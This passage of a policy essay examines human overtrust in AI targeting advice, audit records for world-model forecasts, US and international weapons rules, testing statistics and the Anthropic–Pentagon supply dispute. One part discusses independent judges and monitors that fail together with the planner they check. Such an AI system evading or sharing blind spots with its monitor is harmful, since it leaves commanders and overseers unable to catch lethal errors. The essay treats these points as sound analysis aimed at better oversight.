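*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which civilian participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot that had told them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 people in the second experiment did so 67.3%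 of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Officers in training did better in a different task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

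Both groups also failed to adopt correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may simply have been confident in their own answers. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down. The researchers think training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it because the public had taken the test three years earlier and the cadets were already more accurate in practice rounds.

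Dobos and colleagues found no clear effect of machine advice. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, some with labels imitating those of an AI system. The trainees' decisions on whether to shoot were about the same with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. But the trainees could see the stranger for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong.

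The largest military study, which is Israeli, tested 2,015 military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also measured willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to spot a wrong recommendation. If detailed explanations make people more willing to trust software, they could also make people more willing to act on a wrong forecast.

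These results are more consistent than they seem, because people deferred most in Holbrook's experiments, where the evidence was no longer on the screen, and least in the Australian one, where they could look for themselves. A forecast made at two o'clock of who will be in a building at three is closer to Holbrook's experiments, because there is nothing to look at yet. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the label is true, but even extensive testing can miss the conditions that matter, as it did in the workshop example, where the model had passed many tests but none in winter.

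### What is 20 seconds of approval worth?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Speeding up the process does not have to shorten human review. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets suggested by Lavender, a system that searches data for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept.

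Where a review does last only seconds, its value depends on whether the reviewer knows something the model does not. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 strikes on buildings it predicts are empty, and 30 of them are occupied. A reviewer who sees only the list cannot tell which 30, so refusing one strike in ten on instinct would prevent about three of the wrong strikes and cancel about 97 of the others. A reviewer with fresh drone footage who can recognise 80% of the occupied buildings would prevent 24 wrong strikes. But watching ten minutes of footage for each target would take 167 hours, compared with less than six hours to approve all 1,000 at 20 seconds each.

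A ranked list can also leave out the best option. If all ten entries are different times for striking the workshop, the commander can't select "send a drone first" or "leave it alone" from the list.

The wording of a recommendation also matters, whether it comes from a human or a robot. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% of the cadets changed their answer, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. No comparison group reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still,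 a commander who sees only the fastest plan may choose differently from one who also sees the plan that is best for civilians. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends showing such competing values at the same time.

In the workshop case, the commander had 20 seconds, while the general and the programme office had months to decide how heavily to penalise delay and whether summer tests were enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing parts of human judgement deeper into the system. An inquiry that examined only the commander's 20 seconds would miss those earlier decisions.

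### What a record of the prediction can prove

World models could make such an inquiry easier. A human planner's expectations are often lost or change in the retelling, but a computer can save a rollout with the probability attached to it. In court, a saved forecast of 97% would support the commander's claim of a sincere mistake, whereas one of 60% would be evidence that the commander knew the risk.

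Investigators cannot conclude from one saved forecast that the model was bad, because well-calibrated forecasts of 97% are still wrong three times in a hundred. They would also need the model's other forecasts, including those for buildings that nobody attacked. If 20% of the buildings it rated 97% likely to be empty were occupied in January, the model was badly calibrated in winter, and someone could have discovered this before the strike.

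Models that predict an abstract state are harder to investigate because they produce no images. But Tran reports that Nabla, a medical AI company working with LeCun's firm AMI Labs, expects such systems to leave a clear audit trail because they reason over an explicit internal state.

Nabla is right that engineers can save the state and rerun the model to check that it gives the same answer. But suppose smoke was rising from the workshop's chimney. Engineers could not tell from the state, which is a long list of numbers, whether the model registered the smoke. They could train a second network to look for signs of it in the state, but its output would be another estimate. If the encoder discarded the smoke, only the original video would show that it was there.

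A useful record would therefore contain much more than the winning forecast:

| What to keep | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The original sensor data with times, and a list of known gaps in the training data | Whether the smoke was visible, and who knew about the missing winter footage |
| The exact version of the model, its saved state and its random settings | Whether the model makes the same forecast again |
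| Every plan compared, with its rollouts, its probabilities and any disagreement between networks | Whether the planner considered waiting for a second look |
| The objective, and who set each weight and when | Why speed counted for so much |
| What the commander's screen displayed, for how long, and what else the commander opened | What the commander knew |
| The order, the time of release and the last moment when anyone could stop the attack | Whether anyone could have intervened |
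| A count of the dead by people independent of the unit | What the forecast got wrong |
| The model's forecasts for other buildings, and what was really in them | Whether the error was bad luck or a pattern |

Before the strike, the computer should save the forecast and what the commander's screen showed, with a time stamp that nobody can alter. This record is meant to prevent the kind of after-the-fact reconstruction that Van Riper described in Millennium Challenge. The army and the company would both have reasons to lose an embarrassing record, so a copy should go to an inspector who works for neither.

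## What rules and tests apply before such a system is used?

An inspector with a full record could establish why sixteen people died in the workshop, but only after the strike. Rules that apply before a system goes into service might prevent such a mistake, but most of them cover weapons that choose their own targets. In the workshop example, the world model only provided advice and a commander approved the strike, so many of these rules would not apply to the model.

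### Rules written for weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it needs no operator to choose or approve its targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

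On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

Critics most want to change the directive's definition of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, people read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, although software increasingly merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones. CSIS would count that software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further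 human intervention.

This change would cover a planner that sends its orders straight to a missile battery, but it would still exclude the workshop system because a commander intervened for 20 seconds. If a definition requires the absence of a human, a developer can avoid the rules by adding an approval button.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that changes how an army picks targets is arguably a new method of warfare, even if it only gives advice, but the treaty does not specify how far the phrase extends. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own procedure and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own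 policy.

A one-time legal review suits an artillery shell better than a learned model. Lawyers can examine one shell and assume the next ten thousand will behave the same way, but a world model that developers retrain every month may soon behave quite differently. Article 36 doesn't specify how much change makes a weapon new. A review could still have helped in the workshop case if a lawyer had asked which seasons the army had tested the model in.

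### The November conference in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

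The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft became weaker overnight. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone from the draft by half past three.

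States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves its content and legal force open. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as the states that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A new one would also need to define lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that countries in international talks have not agreed on a definition. Even a strong treaty might stop a drone from using a world model to choose whom to attack but allow a headquarters to use the same model to rank its attacks.

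### The American testing manual

The Department of Defense's testing rules cover more kinds of software than its weapons rules do. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, so it can cover a planning aid with no weapon attached.

But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until methods for testing them mature. DreamerV3 learned its policy by reinforcement learning, and Genie is generative AI. V-JEPA 2, which predicts abstract codes, might count as another advanced type. A simple network that has learned from flight records how a drone moves would probably still fall under the manual. The manual therefore has no procedure for many of the systems that most need one. The exclusion may reflect a real lack of test methods, since the Department of Defense's *Developmental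 Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the tools for assessing such systems as "still emerging".

Tran makes a different criticism, that the manual requires tests of the finished system but does not address whether the simulated world in which the system learned is trustworthy. This is mostly right, with one important exception. The manual requires testers to validate any simulation they use as evidence of how well a system works, and this can include a simulator that the developers also used.

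If a company trains a drone's policy inside a learned world model, someone has to validate that world model when testers run the drone in it and count the results as test evidence. If the testers fly the real drone instead, nobody has a specific duty to check the world model, although the company must document its training data and give the testers access to the data.

A simulator's faults matter even if a pilot who learned on it can pass a demanding flight test and fly. Real tests are expensive and few, and knowing the faults helps testers decide what to test. For example, testers who knew that the simulated world had no winter would make sure to fly in winter.

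The manual's rules on test data have a related weakness, because they allow the data to be synthetic. Testers must keep an independent set that the developers never see and that has "no common instance" with the training data. It must include some examples unlike those in training, but a thousand new scenes from the generator that produced the training data could satisfy the wording. If that generator never produces scenes of families sheltering in a workshop, neither set will include them. Test plans do have to describe how the two sets are related, so a careful tester could notice the problem.

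### What would an adequate test involve?

A world model should have to predict events it could not have learned in training. For a headquarters planner, the best peacetime events for this are exercises with real units. Developers would keep whole exercises out of the training data, because neighbouring minutes of the same exercise are too alike to train on one and fairly test on the other. Testers would save each forecast before the event and compare it with what the units then did.

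The number of forecasts can make this evidence look stronger than it is. If each exercise supplies $m$ forecasts, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten exercises with 100 forecasts each supply 1,000 forecasts. With a correlation of 0.1, these are worth about 92, and no number of extra forecasts from the same ten exercises could bring the total above 100.

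Testers also need to check calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose 80% of the buildings in a town are empty. A model that rates every building 80% likely to be empty is perfectly calibrated, yet it cannot tell an officer which ones hold people. A better model rates three-quarters of the buildings at 97% and the rest at 29%, and those figures are right too. The *Brier score* shows the difference:

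$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability that building $i$ is empty, and $y_i$ is 1 if the building is empty and 0 if it is occupied. A lower score is better, and the two models score 0.16 and 0.07. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures and lets each programme choose others. None of those three directly tests whether buildings given a 97% chance of being empty turn out to be empty 97% of the time.

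Because of the optimiser's curse, testers should check calibration both for all the plans the planner considers and separately for those it selects. Good test scores may not carry over to operations, a problem CNAS (2025) raises about technical measures of military AI in general.

An exercise also needs an opponent who is trying to win. The opposing team should study the planner between rounds and play it again. The controllers should let the result stand, unlike those in Millennium Challenge, who overruled it. If the planner wins 80% of its battles in the first round, 60% in the second and 30% in the third, its average is 57%, but it will win closer to 30% against an enemy who has learned its habits.

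The manual requires tests on unfamiliar examples to show that a system still performs well on them. Testers should also check whether the system recognises these examples as unfamiliar. Suppose a model has learned only from summer footage, and 100 of 1,000 test scenes show winter. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes is useful if it sounds for 90 of the winter scenes and 45 of the other 900. If it sounds for 600 of the other 900, operators will soon ignore it.

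Finally, the planner needs a separate judge of whether its plans worked, and like a safety monitor, that judge should not rely on the planner's own world model. Wang and colleagues warn that even shared data can make a judge and the system it judges fail together. If the planner's model mistakes 5% of buses for trucks, a judge that uses the same model will miss all those mistakes. A judge with the same error rate but unrelated errors would miss only one in twenty, leaving 0.25% of buses misidentified. If it shared half the planner's errors, 2.5% would stay misidentified. People who inspect the inside of the building are better judges than either kind of model.

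### How many trials does a rare failure take to find?

If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1%,

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

A system that fails in 1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers therefore need about 300 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For any small failure rate $p$, they need roughly $3/p$ failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$.

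| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Failures in 1,000 strikes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |

If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in all to support the same claim about a 1% failure rate. That rate is an undemanding standard at the pace of the Iran campaign, where American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day.

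A computer can run 300 simulated battles in an afternoon, but the results would only show how the simulator behaves. Real trials are slow, and errors within the same exercise are often correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, an exercise provides less information than ten independent trials, however many trials it includes, so matching 300 independent trials would take more than 30 exercises.

A supplier could also pass by luck if allowed to repeat the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A fair report would therefore list every attempt. Developers who retrain the model after a pass would need to show that the earlier trials still apply to the new version.

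The calculation holds only if the trials resemble later use. An enemy who discovers what makes the system fail will create those conditions on purpose, and 300 failure-free trials against other opponents do not limit how often that can happen.

### Proposals for limits

Many of the American proposals appear in a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while emphasising human responsibility. The final law could differ.

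| Proposal | Who supports it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit some autonomous weapons | Stop Killer Robots, the Red Cross | Major powers can stay out, and advisory software is not covered |
| Require human judgment | The Pentagon, the Senate committee | Approval can take seconds |
| Limit what a prediction may authorise | The Senate committee, for nuclear launch | Some decisions cannot wait for other evidence |
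| Set testing standards | The Pentagon, the Senate committee | No test recreates a war |
| Let suppliers restrict use | Anthropic | A company could overrule an elected government |

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is the proposed prohibition most relevant to world models, because a weapon steered by an abstract world model might fall into the second category. Enforcement would be hard because inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for permission to fire.

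The Senate draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Pentagon policy into law. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The draft spells out some of what the phrase requires, including ways to intervene or stop the system, enough data for operators to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. These measures would help operators and investigators, but would not give a commander more than 20 seconds or stop people from deferring to a wrong recommendation.

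The same draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A similar but broader rule could apply to conventional strikes. Commanders could use a forecast to delay a strike, cancel it or send a drone to look, but never as the only evidence that a building is empty. In the workshop case, this rule would have required someone to check. Some targets would be missed, and the rule would need an exception for defences against incoming missiles, where there may be no time to gather other evidence. But it would cover advisory software, which most of the other rules do not.

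The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, leaving too little to run many large exercises.

Tran suggests that if testing before use works less well for world models, regulators may rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability afterwards. These measures work for cars because drivers report crashes and manufacturers can trace them to a part. They would work less well for air strikes, since armies often do not count the dead and may record a bus they hit as a destroyed truck.

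### Limits set by a supplier

A company can try to set limits on use in its contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its language model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A company selling a learned world model of the battlefield, rather than a language model, could ask for similar terms.

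Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

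The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of acting against the memorandum's policies, although this requirement can be waived for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as ending contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, because a company can ask for a limit in a contract without being able to switch the system off.

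The government is reasonably concerned that soldiers could lose a system in the middle of a battle because an executive objects to the war. Voters cannot remove that executive as they can a government. CSIS goes further and argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect it from executives' decisions. The ban on unapproved changes would also help testers, because if a company alters a model after testing, as may have happened with Sora 2, the earlier results may no longer apply.

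But suppliers often know a model's weaknesses better than its users do. If the company in the workshop example had discovered in December that its model failed in winter, it could not have disabled or corrected the model without permission, only warned the army and hoped that someone acted. A contract could deny the company the power to disable the model but require it to report such faults at once, and require the army to stop using the model in those conditions until new tests are complete.
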